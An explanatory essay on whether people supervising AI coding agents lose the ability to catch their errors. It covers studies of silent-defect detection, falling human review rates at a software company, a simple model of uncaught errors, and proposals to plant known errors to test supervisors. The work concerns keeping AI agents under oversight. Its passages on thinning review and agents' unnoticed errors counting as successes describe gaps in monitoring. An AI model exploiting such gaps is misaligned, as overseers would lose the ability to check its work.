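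The evidence that skills fade is weaker than their slogan suggests. The brain recordings they cite, of people writing essays with ChatGPT, are poor evidence even about essays. The paid testers got worse within a session, but they may just have been tired. Only a comparison over months with people who kept doing the work by hand could show a lasting decline.

Supervising an agent evidently doesn't always make people worse at it, at least over a single session with feedback. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. They checked about as often as before but chose better tests and recognised more of the defects. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain.

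Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent acts and asks for authorisation, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. This is reasonable for long, unfamiliar jobs, but feedback could help people adjust faster. They propose one way to provide it, which is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether supervisors catch them. They also recommend letting agents finish a logical unit of work before asking for review, and having people regularly do the task without AI.

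### Twice the output without more reversals

If supervisors were losing control of agents' work, we would expect companies that rely on agents to undo more of it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They tracked 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of proposed code changes as written by AI. The average active developer proposed 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

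The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same codebase than to add a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and they come from working software rather than short laboratory tasks.

Human review did become thinner. The share of changes that another person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Total output had roughly tripled, partly because more developers were contributing. For every 100 changes in early 2025, the figures work out as follows:

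| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by another person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by another person | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers were therefore commenting on more changes than before, but nine times as many went through without any human review. Automatic reviewers covered 84% of changes by the end, up from about 19%, and may have caught errors that people would otherwise have found.

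He and colleagues acknowledge that reversals are a short-term measure that misses many defects. Someone has to notice a fault before they can undo it, so fewer careful readers could also mean fewer reversals. The refund defect might go unnoticed for months. Reversals also don't show whether the developers could take over if an agent couldn't repair the system, or how long the repair would take them.

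Reduced review may also be concentrated among a few people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public AI projects, the rate of human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for other changes. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that some very active contributors caused it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

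### Do agents improve faster than supervisors decline?

Supervisors could get worse at catching errors while their agents' work still became safer. If an agent makes a silent error in a fraction *f* of tasks and its supervisor catches a fraction *c* of those errors, the share of tasks with an uncaught error is

*f* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose an agent makes silent errors in 10% of tasks and its supervisor catches 60% of them. Uncaught errors then affect 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% of tasks. If a better agent makes silent errors in 3% of tasks but the supervisor, now less attentive, catches only 20% of them, the figure falls to 0.03 × 0.80 = 2.4%. Once the agent's error rate drops below 4%, uncaught errors affect a smaller share of tasks than before, even if the supervisor catches nothing.

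That comparison is per task. If the better agent leads the company to run 3,000 tasks instead of 1,000, uncaught errors rise from 40 to 72. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. Agents that rarely fail will get bigger jobs and more access, so each failure could do more damage. Passi and Singh also warn that reliable agents can be harder to oversee because their users become complacent.

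Supervisors of agents have one advantage over pilots. When an autopilot disconnects, the pilot has to fly, but a programmer who notices a defect can usually ask an agent to fix it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who recognised the defect through their own tests fixed it in 26 of 30 cases. If that holds for larger jobs, losing the ability to write code by hand matters less than losing the ability to notice defects. Coding skill would still matter when the agent is unavailable or can't solve the problem.

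Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent may have needed less help, but interventions would also fall if people noticed fewer errors, and an unnoticed error could count as a success.

To find out which is happening, a company would have to measure *f* and *c* separately. It could have experts check a random sample of finished work every month to estimate how often the agents make errors. It could also plant errors of constant difficulty, record how many the supervisors caught and how long they took to repair them, and remove the rest before they did harm. An occasional exercise without agents would show whether the staff could still take over.
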